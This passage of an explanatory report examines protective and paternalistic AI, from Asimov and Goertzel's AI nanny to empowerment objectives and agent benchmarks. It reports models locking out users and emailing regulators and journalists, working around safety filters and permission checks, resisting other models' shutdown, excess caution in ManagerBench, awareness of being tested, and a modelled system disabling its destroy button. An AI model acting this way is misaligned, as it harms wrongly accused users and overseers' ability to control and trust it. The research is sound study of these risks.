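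Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from 1942, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The inaction clause makes the law a protective objective. In "Little Lost Robot", people work in low doses of radiation that are safe for them but fatal to robots, and the robots keep destroying themselves in needless rescues. The engineers remove the clause from some robots. A robot without the clause could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then choose not to.

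In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines run the world economy and secretly damage the careers and companies of people who oppose them. They have extended the First Law from each person to humanity as a whole, and have concluded that humanity needs them in charge. Asimov's later novels state this as a "Zeroth Law" that overrides the others. One of his robots admits that this law is difficult to apply because injury to a person can be estimated, while humanity is an abstraction.

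These stories describe two failures, though fiction isn't evidence about real machines. The humanoids protect every person from every harm, including harms the person would choose to risk. The Machines protect humanity as a whole, which allows them to hurt individuals.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Goertzel proposed deliberately building an AI guardian. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent technological catastrophes while people worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. Goertzel agreed that the idea was odious, but thought the same of government, which also seems necessary.

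The argument has five premises. Halting technological progress is impractical. Small groups will be able to do more and more damage. People will become less able to spot and stop them. An AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel built several limits into the design. The nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to suggestions that it had misread its goals, and it would give up control within 200 years.

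These limits are weaker than they look. The majority rule gives little protection to a small group such as the Batwa, and the nanny would have to predict what the majority thinks. It would have to block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, which could include a way to switch it off. After 200 years it would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. If people solved the safety problem after 20 years, they would still have to wait another 180. If they hadn't solved it by the end, Goertzel suggests they might launch the nanny again. The abstract of a later journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, allows for a nanny that holds back superhuman AI forever.

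Goertzel acknowledged that installing the nanny would take either unusual cooperation between governments or one party acting without everyone else's permission. He answered only "Oops" to the objection that people couldn't undo the mistake if somebody found a fatal flaw after the launch.

It is also doubtful that a nanny AI would be easier to build. The wiki entry *nanny ai* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's argument that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making any powerful AI safe. Goertzel expected AI systems to have explicit, written goals, but conceded that the job might be harder if designers poorly understood how their system represented things. Today's language models are closer to that harder case because they learn their behaviour in training.

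### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it is done without that person's consent, and it is done only because of a belief that it will make them better off. The humanoids' bans meet these conditions, but evicting the Batwa did not, because it was done to protect gorillas.

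Soft paternalism allows interference only to find out whether people are acting voluntarily and know what they are doing. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and doesn't speak the language of the people trying to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him to find out whether he knew about the damage, then let him cross if he still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

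Paternalists also differ in whether they override only people's means or their ends as well. A weak paternalist will make people who value safety more than convenience wear seat belts, because driving without one defeats their own aim. A strong paternalist will also overrule people who really do prefer feeling the wind in their hair to wearing a helmet.

An agent that maximises survival is a hard paternalist by default, because a death lowers its score by the same amount whether or not the person understood the risk.

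### When paternalism is unjustified

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives a more detailed test. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. In its example of justified paternalism, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and a friend drags him off. This is justified because the friend knows where he wants to go, the man doesn't realise his mistake, there is no time to explain, and a tug on the arm does little harm. Stopping the whole train would be disproportionate.

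Paternalism is unjustified if any of these conditions fails. London and Heidari mention a monitoring system that someone buys because they worry about another person's safety. The table gives a more detailed version, in which a son installs the system in his elderly mother's home.

| Paternalism is unjustified if | The monitored mother |
|---|---|
| The guardian has misjudged the person's values | Her son assumes that safety comes first, but she cares more about privacy |
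| The person is acting on informed, considered values | She knows that she might fall with nobody there, and accepts the risk |
| The guardian could have given her the information instead | He could have explained the risk over lunch |
| The burden is greater than the risk it prevents | She loses her privacy every day, to guard against a fall that may never happen |

The son fails the first three tests, so the monitoring is unjustified even if the risk of a fall is high.

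London and Heidari also state a general condition that an interference must leave the person with an option at least as good as each of the best ways of living she could have chosen before. A way of living counts as one of the best if no available alternative beats it by her own values. They score each value separately, so more of one can't make up for less of another. For example, if the mother's present life rates 6 for safety and 9 for privacy, and her best option under monitoring rates 10 and 6, the total rises from 15 to 16. The monitoring still fails the condition because she has lost privacy. The condition therefore works like a hard constraint rather than a cost term, which would have allowed the trade.

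Some AI systems could pass the test. A car that brakes when its driver is distracted has no time to explain. London and Heidari also include software that people install on themselves to block messages they might send when drunk, although this might not be paternalism under the encyclopedia's definition, since the user agreed to it. But an AI system that can talk to people will usually have time to warn them, so lack of time will rarely justify its interference. London and Heidari expect guardians to misjudge other people's values often, and they don't intend software to apply their model automatically.

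### Can an AI that does what people want still weaken them?

A guardian might try to avoid paternalism by doing only what people want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this isn't enough.

1. An intent-aligned system, meaning one that tries to do what people intend, looks for actions that people will approve of.
2. What people want depends partly on their surroundings, including the AI.
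3. Simplifying people's wants can be easier than satisfying complicated ones.
4. People can feel in control when they aren't, so they won't reliably object.
5. The system will therefore tend to narrow what people want and can do, unless its objective counts that as a loss.

This can happen even if the system doesn't seek power or deceive anyone. The fault is again a missing term in the objective. Mitelut and colleagues propose adding a separate term for people's future ability to choose and reach their goals.

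In the simplest simulation illustrating the argument, a person picks at random among four options that pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. Each option is worth one point on average, but an AI learning from the results ranks them top 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, because luck distorts its estimates.

In a more complex simulation, the person's valuations of four equally good options drifted at random for 10,000 steps, and the person went on choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and slightly raised the person's valuation of it. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but it always favoured the leading option, and eventually the person chose almost nothing else. The person also earned more reward than without the AI, so a score based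 on reward would show an improvement. An AI given only the person's original values still narrowed the person's choices, but by less.

This shows that a small, consistent influence can outweigh a large random one. It doesn't show that AI systems would learn to influence people, because the researchers programmed the nudge. The simulated person also never gets bored, talks to friends or switches the AI off.

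Evidence from real users supports parts of the argument. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The researchers, two of whom worked for Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some worrying conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users to send word for word, and some users later regretted sending its drafts.

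Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. This fits the claim that user approval won't reliably stop people from losing control, though Sharma and colleagues note that people may simply like to defer. The share of such conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

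People can also lose skills. In randomised trials with 1,222 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that AI help improved people's results while they had it, but that they did worse and gave up more often once it was gone. On fraction problems, people who had lost their AI help solved 57%, compared with 73% for those who never had it (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). Losing a skill isn't always disempowering, as few people who have satellite navigation need to steer by the stars. The loss matters more if the help is unreliable or might disappear.

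These studies make it hard to treat approval as proof that people are still in control. But they don't show people's options shrinking over years, or an AI system simplifying its users because that was easier than helping them. The claim that intent-aligned systems generally deplete agency is still a plausible hypothesis.

### The fence at the top of the stairs

Protection can also increase people's power. A fence at the top of the stairs stops a small child from going down alone, but a bad fall could restrict the child far more. Suppose the fence removes one of the child's 100 options for two years, a loss of 2 option-years. Without the fence, the child has a 1% chance of an injury that removes 50 options for 60 years, an expected loss of 30 option-years. A guardian that cared only about the child's future options would put up the fence. The same reasoning supports some restrictions on adults,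 such as limits on drugs that destroy a person's ability to choose. So an agent that protects people's power to act might not need a separate safety goal.

This is a good reply to the claim that safety and power always conflict. But counting options also justifies restrictions that most adults would resent. If the climber from the earlier example has 40 years ahead of her, a yearly risk of 0.1% shortens her life by about 0.8 years on average. With 100 options, she loses 80 option-years to the risk but only 40 to a ban, so the guardian bans climbing. If climbing matters to her as much as ten of her other options, she loses 400 to the ban and about 87 to the risk, so the guardian should let her climb.

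The guardian therefore has to know how much climbing matters to her and whether she is making a mistake. If it assumes that adults always choose perfectly, it will see no need for fences or insulated electrical sockets, but if it allows for mistakes, it needs a theory of which choices are mistakes. The climber's choices are the main evidence of what she values, and they are also what the guardian is considering overruling. They are even weaker evidence if an AI has already influenced them.

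One response is that the guardian doesn't need such a theory because, like a parent, it can use its better knowledge to predict what will happen. That works when someone is mistaken about a fact, such as not knowing that a bridge is damaged, but not when the climber knows the odds as well as the guardian does and accepts them.

Under soft paternalism, the guardian tells her the odds and accepts her answer. This avoids much of the problem, but some people will die whom a stricter guardian would have saved. The guardian also needs a way to recognise people who can't make the decision, for example because of severe dementia. London and Heidari note that a proxy should then try to choose what the person would have chosen, which still requires knowing the person's values.

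### Would AI preserve people as people preserve nature?

In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject some people's hope that powerful AI would look after humans without any special design, much as conservationists look after rare species. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that survival without control is a likely outcome if AI development continues on its present course and soon produces AI that can advance technology without human help.

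| View | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The hope | AI will have some drive to preserve the world it came from, and will be capable enough to protect people easily | People survive, perhaps comfortably |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | AI will probably have strange desires of its own; even a humanlike drive to preserve would be selective and mixed with others | A drive to preserve doesn't secure a good future for people |
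| Survival without control | AI will care about people at least slightly; keeping them will cost it very little; it will have no use for them, and so no reason to exploit them; it will keep most of the resources | People live well but permanently lack power |

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out largely unnoticed. Many people would gladly eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, or alter parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI with similar impulses might keep the parts of humanity it liked and change the rest, perhaps by creating people who can't feel lonely. This is a strong objection to relying on a drive to preserve, but mixed values needn't make things worse, because some of an AI's other values could favour leaving people free to choose.

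The essay on permanent disempowerment predicts a better life for people than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because it assumes that AI will care about them a little, perhaps from training on human writing. It argues that species now face extinction mainly where saving them requires some sacrifice, and that farm animals suffer because people profit from them. Neither reason would apply to humans living alongside a very advanced AI. But humanity would receive only a tiny share of the matter and energy within reach, which would permanently limit what people could become.

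Commenters on the essay doubted this arrangement would be stable. If AI valued people slightly less than the resources they used, people could die out. The danger might be greatest early on, when an AI in a hurry could have a use for the Earth's own materials. One commenter cited humanity's treatment of Indigenous peoples and extinct species. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to keep humans alive.

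In this analogy people take the place of the gorillas, so even successful conservation is only partly reassuring. The gorillas of Kahuzi-Biega have guards and a legal boundary, but no say in either. The analogy therefore gives more reason to think that people would survive under a protective AI than that they would keep control.

It may not even support the survival of anyone now alive. One commenter in the discussion concedes that an AI sufficiently unwilling to spend resources on people could let humanity die out and restart it later from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve humanity in the abstract but kill every living person.

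## What language-model agents do when they act to prevent harm

A language-model agent's aims come from its training and written instructions, usually without a formula that scores outcomes, so a protective objective can be as vague as an instruction to act in the public interest. Developers have tested what such agents do when they come across wrongdoing, and researchers have measured how often agents exceed their permissions in everyday tasks.

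### Lock-outs and emails to outsiders

In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for Claude Opus 4. In some tests the model locked users out of computer systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement with evidence against them. It frequently did this kind of thing when three conditions held:

1. The users were doing something egregiously wrong.
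2. The model had access to a command line, through which it could control a computer.
3. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) included something like "take initiative", "act boldly" or "consider your impact".

Subtler prompts led to similar but somewhat less extreme actions.

In one test, the model worked as an information assistant at a simulated drug company. Its system prompt told it to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. While looking into a simple question from a simulated user, the model found loosely related evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. In a single turn, before the user could intervene, it emailed the US drug regulator and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

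A lock-out is a clear case of exclusion. Anthropic says this kind of intervention may be appropriate in principle, but warns that it could misfire if the agent has incomplete or misleading information. In a real company, a damning memo might be a forgery, a training exercise or one side of a dispute, and an agent that sees only the files may be unable to tell.

False reports of fraud could easily outnumber correct ones, because serious fraud is rare. Suppose agents carry out a million office tasks, 100 of which involve fraud. They report 90 of those 100, and wrongly report one in every 1,000 of the rest. That makes about 1,000 false reports, so about 8% of reports are true. If the agents also locked out everyone they reported, most of the people they excluded would be innocent.

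Earlier Claude models also behaved like this, though Opus 4 did so somewhat more readily. Anthropic used software to search 414 simulated conversations with each model for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 cases for Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Sonnet 4. Opus 4 showed the same initiative in harmless ways, such as tidying a whole piece of code when asked for one specific change.

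### What Anthropic has reported about later models

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 engaged in risky behaviour on its own initiative less than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, reports that the model was less likely than previous ones to ignore explicit constraints. But it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

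The September card also covers use inside the company. Monitoring found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

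All of these measures are broader than the 2025 finding, so they can't show how often a newer model would lock out a user it suspected of fraud. They suggest that the more common problem in practice is an agent that goes beyond what it was clearly permitted to do in order to finish a task. Protective behaviour can also appear without any instruction to protect. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models have acted to prevent the shutdown of other models.

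### Whether machines should report wrongdoing

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents should be able to report wrongdoing, but only under rules. They discuss a definition from Agrawal and colleagues, who built the WhistleBench test set. Under this definition, a model whistleblows when it tries to send information outside the conversation without the user's instruction or confirmation, whether or not the report is justified. This includes messages to the company's own compliance team.

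An AI agent answers to at least two parties, the producer that makes or deploys it and the user it serves, whereas an employee considering whistleblowing has one employer. Slavkovik and colleagues think the case for reporting is strongest against producers, who know far more about what their products do than users can find out. For example, websites have collected personal data without consent, and a machine that records consent could alert an auditor.

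They are much more cautious about reports on users. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke from a teenager's room, and say the machine's duty is unclear in both cases. They think the law should protect privacy in the home very strongly. They treat such disclosures as possible exceptions to confidentiality and reserve the word "whistleblowing" for reports about producers.

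The proposed system accepts an agent's report as whistleblowing only if the agent had privileged access to the information, the allegation is serious, no reliable evidence contradicts it, and the agent used an authorised channel. The agent must go first to the internal compliance office, and can go to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter is urgent or the internal route fails. Investigators then check the claim.

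The drug-company email would not have met the requirements, because the model used ordinary email and a news organisation isn't an authorised channel. Whether the model could have gone straight to the regulator depends on the test for urgency. Its email claimed that executives would soon destroy the original data, which would be a good reason to hurry if true. But if the agent decides for itself what is urgent, the requirement to report internally first won't restrain it much.

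Slavkovik and colleagues raise several problems with their own proposal. Producers have little reason to pay for a machine that reports on them, and attackers might exploit the reporting channel to obtain confidential information. It is also unclear who would be liable for a false report, or whether the European Union's whistleblower protections would cover an engineer who builds a reporting machine. They want governments to settle the legal problems.

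Reporting internally first seems the best available option, because a mistaken internal report is much easier to correct than an email to a journalist. The scheme covers only disclosure, so it would not authorise an agent to lock anybody out.

### Why good outcomes can hide overreach

Most safety tests for agents score the consequences of an agent's actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a woman who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its list, but also archives several threads and deletes some promotional emails. She loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a test of consequences, even though she had asked only for suggestions and it took the decision away from her.

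A test can omit people's control over their own decisions, just as an objective can. If the test counts only damage, an agent that makes decisions for people gets a perfect score as long as those decisions turn out well, and a developer who relies on the test has no reason to correct the agent.

AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures overreach directly. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task has an instruction, a test for completion and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. The agent is technically able to take those actions. It can also put questions to a simulated user, who answers them but doesn't volunteer what the limits are.

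One study ran four models from 2026 at two levels of reasoning effort, each with three different sets of agent software. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst.

| Comparison | Runs with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| The action would do direct harm, or would not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
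| Malicious instructions planted in the agent's material, or ordinary pressures | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| The agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant, so the agents showed no clear tendency to hold back when overreach would do damage. Tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all overreach, and a test of consequences would have missed those cases. In the third row, ordinary pressures led to more overreach than planted instructions did, which suggests that protection against attackers won't solve the problem.

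AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorised actions that its designers listed for each task, so the agents may have overreached more often than 19.2% of the time. The tasks are also short, and few are likely to resemble guarding a forest or a drug trial. They test whether agents exceed their authority, a habit that would make a guardian dangerous, but not how agents behave as guardians.

### Whether agents ask first

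The last row of the table suggests that asking helps. After Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked. They didn't randomly assign which agents asked, so some of this difference could come from the kinds of task that prompt a question.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when agents act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction and a proposed action. In 48 pairs, the two scenarios differ mainly in one feature, such as whether the user requested the action or whether it is reversible. In one pair, the agent would move a file to the trash in one scenario and permanently delete it in the other.

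Ten models judged every scenario five times. When the user had not requested the action, each model's approval rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible lowered approval by 17 to 63 points, while making it visible to other people had almost no effect.

The models judged strictly, but when Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, every model asked the user less often than it had when judging.

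| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Asked the user when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |

The two settings differ in several ways. When acting, the models were given no proposed action and no mention of permission, and had to work out the steps themselves. It isn't known which difference caused the drop. Even so, a developer can't infer from an agent's questionnaire answers that it will ask in practice.

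Asking first did little to hold agents back when the question was clear. When a plain "yes" fully answered their question, they went ahead in 97.5% of cases. Explicit rules also helped, and three models given a written policy on when to act made the right choice at least 97% of the time. DelegationBench's reference answers come from three computer science students who often disagreed, so the benchmark is better evidence of how models change their behaviour than of whether they are right.

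Asking the user first doesn't solve the drug-company case, because the user may be involved in the fraud and would then say no. But an agent that acts without asking will sometimes punish an innocent person. Slavkovik and colleagues propose sending the question to someone else in the organisation, which partly avoids this dilemma, although that person may be involved too.

### Excess caution

An agent can also be overprotective by refusing to accept small losses. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having language models act as managers. In 1,428 scenarios, the model chose between an option that met its business goal but harmed people and a safe option that served the goal less well. In 1,012 control scenarios, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and its benefit clearly outweighed the damage.

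| Model | Avoided harm to people | Accepted damage to objects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either of them is low. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly always protected people, but it protected furniture almost as strictly, so its combined score is 2 × 95.87 × 12.85 / (95.87 + 12.85), or 22.7.

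The models and human judges agreed on how harmful each option was, so Simhi and colleagues conclude that the problem is how models set priorities. The size of the benefit had little effect on the choices of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which treated avoiding harm to people much like a hard constraint. That is defensible for people, but a guardian that applied the same constraint to objects might bar a woman from a forest over a few broken branches.

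Developers have since replaced all of these models. The scenarios also allowed only two choices, so an agent couldn't look for a third option or ask anyone. DelegationBench found a milder version of the fault in newer models, which asked or declined in 19% to 29% of the cases where most of the students would have acted.

Several GPT models in DelegationBench acted in more than half of the cases where the students would have stopped, and also hesitated in about a fifth of the cases where the students would have gone ahead. Making such a model more cautious overall would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

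### What staged tests can and can't show

Staged tests can show that a model is capable of locking a user out, and under what conditions. They can also compare models, or show that changing one instruction changes the behaviour. But they can't show how often it happens in real use, which depends on two quantities:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the agent acts in it

A test estimates how often an agent acts in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises in real use. If an agent locks users out in half of the tests, but only one real task in 100,000 combines serious wrongdoing with the necessary tools and instructions, it will lock someone out in five tasks per million. Anthropic makes a similar point about its audits, in which AI testers followed instructions that staff had written. A model can't report wrongdoing unless the testers stage some, so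 the absolute scores depend on a largely arbitrary choice of scenarios, but they are still useful for comparing models.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In 2025 software found possible remarks about being tested in only 5 of the 414 Opus 4 conversations. By late 2026 Anthropic was also examining models' internal activity for signs that recognising a test had affected their choices. The November 2026 post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such signs in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't show how much awareness has grown.

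The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might send a dramatic email because it expects no real person to receive it. Until developers measure this effect, a good audit result for such a model is weaker evidence than it looks.

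### Disempowerment in real conversations

Records of real use avoid these problems but have others. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million Claude conversations, all from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is narrower than a lasting loss of power, and it can happen to someone who keeps all their abilities. In the researchers' example, a person who wants to save a forest has an AI write a comment on a planned development, and the comment misstates the person's view.

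A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly rated the potential for disempowerment.

| What could be distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements, as when a user hands over moral decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions, as when a user hands over personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

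The last column also includes cases from conversations with only moderate potential. Its figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. At the rate found for beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 cases of severe potential.

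Some of the worst conversations resemble a mistaken whistleblower report. Users thought relatives, colleagues or officials were persecuting them, and the AI treated everyday events as proof. In other conversations, it called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about the relationship. In both cases, the AI sided with a user who seemed to need protection and judged other people without hearing their side.

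## Objectives that reward preserving human power

A guardian can disempower people without lowering its score if nothing in its objective measures their power. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI systems whose objective is people's power. This requires a definition of power that a computer can calculate, and a popular one comes from research on how animals and robots adapt to their surroundings.

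### Empowerment, measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's actions as messages that travel through the world and back to the agent's own senses. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is their mutual information, or how many bits S reveals about A. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions.

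In the simplest case, a person has k actions that each lead for certain to a different result, and E is log₂ k. Eight paths to eight places give 3 bits. If a park closes four of the paths, 2 bits remain, and if it closes all but one, 0 bits remain. Eight paths to the same gate also give 0 bits, because the person ends up there whichever path they choose. Unreliable actions count for less. Two buttons with different effects would give 1 bit if they always worked, but only 0.53 bits if each had a 10% chance of doing what the other is meant to do.

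In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed a replacement for Asimov's laws of robotics that included keeping people's empowerment high. Other researchers have since trained assistants to raise a person's empowerment. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants.

### Influence that nobody wants

The drawback is that empowerment also counts useless influence. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash its own eyes can see. An animal evolving to maximise empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, even if they were useless.

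*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how badly this can mislead an assistant. A person has one of four possible goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can provide either working controls or a panel of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none.

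| | Switch panel | Working controls |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable courses of events | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.7 bits |
| Goals the person can reach | None | All four |

An assistant that maximises empowerment provides the panel. By the same measure, a television with 512 channels gives 9 bits of empowerment to a family evicted from a forest, even if the family has lost every option it cared about.

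The panel is a contrived case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments that contained no useless options. Empowerment and a score based on reaching goals tended to rank the same states highly, but their average rank correlation was only 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Heitzig and Potham's objective

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) measure a person's power by the goals that person could reach. Their system considers a wide range of goals a person might have and estimates how well the person would do at each one if they pursued it, without trying to learn what anyone currently wants. Heitzig and Potham derive most of their formulas from axioms, such as the principle that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement.

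C measures a person's ability to attain a goal. It is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the average value of C at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach. Relative reachability discounts in a similar way, but it measures what the agent can reach.

**One person's power.** The system combines these abilities across all the possible goals:

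I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2, which squares C and so favours reliable options. A person who can choose among k certain goals again has log₂ k bits, so two certain goals give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits.

**Everyone's power at one moment.** The system then combines people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person adds a shortfall of 2^(−ξI), which shrinks as that person's power grows. P rises as the total shortfall falls. The inequality parameter ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power.

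| Certain options | Power | Shortfall when ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.0625 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.0156 |

Four people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1. If the system takes away one person's last bit, that person's shortfall alone is 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other three gain. In general, if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 other people and each starts with 1 bit, no gain to them can make up for this loss.

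With a fourth beneficiary, the guarantee fails. Five people with 1 bit each have a total shortfall of 1.25. If one loses everything and the other four rise to 3 bits, the total falls to 1.06, and the system counts this as an improvement. Preventing gains to a million others from outweighing one person's loss would require a ξ of about 20. This matters for conservation because the people who benefit from a park can vastly outnumber the people evicted for it. The formula protects the weak much better than a simple sum would, but it is still a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

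**Power over time.** The final layer looks at all the ways the future might unfold from the present moment:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηPᵤ))^ρ]

Here Pᵤ is everyone's power u steps from now, γ discounts later steps, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η penalises uneven power over time. With η at 1 and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits each give a sum of 0.5, while one step at 1 bit and one at 3 bits give a worse sum of 0.625. The parameter ρ penalises uncertainty.

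The system is more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest L. Heitzig and Potham limit the optimisation because their measures will almost certainly miss something important about power, and full maximisation could push whatever is missing to an extreme. They also mention using the measure as a condition instead, so that a system could help its user only in ways that didn't reduce people's power in the long run.

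### Confirmation, commitments and menus

Heitzig and Potham worked out how such a system would behave in several small models. In one, a person wants the system to do either A or B, but names the wrong one 10% of the time. The system can act at once or ask the person to confirm first. If the answers don't all match, they start again.

| Confirmations requested | Person's ability to get what they want |
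|---|---|
| None | 0.891 |
| One | 0.964 |
| Two | 0.958 |

The system therefore asks the person once. A second check would catch more mistakes, but the delay and the added chances for error would outweigh that benefit. Before an irreversible act, the system has another reason to ask, which is that asking lets the person keep the choice for longer. It still obeys in the end because the person couldn't reach the goal if it never did.

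The system also makes binding commitments, for instance by labelling a button with what the system will do when someone presses it. People who know how the system will react can plan better and so reach more goals. Heitzig and Potham prove this for a single, perfectly rational person, so it is less certain for real people.

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have too many choices. An assistant that maximised empowerment would instead offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham also expect theirs to follow helpful social norms and usually to divide resources equally.

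The objective has had little testing so far. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained an earlier version in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from their goal. The system didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help, but the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test whether the system treats people fairly.

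### The button that would destroy the system

The most important result for protective objectives concerns a system that people can pause with one button and destroy with another, but which can disable either button. A working button adds to a person's power by giving them the option to stop the system. But pressing it also takes away the system's help, temporarily if the system is paused and permanently if it is destroyed. Heitzig and Potham found that for most settings the system disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it predicts that people will use the buttons too often, or its help makes too much difference to them.

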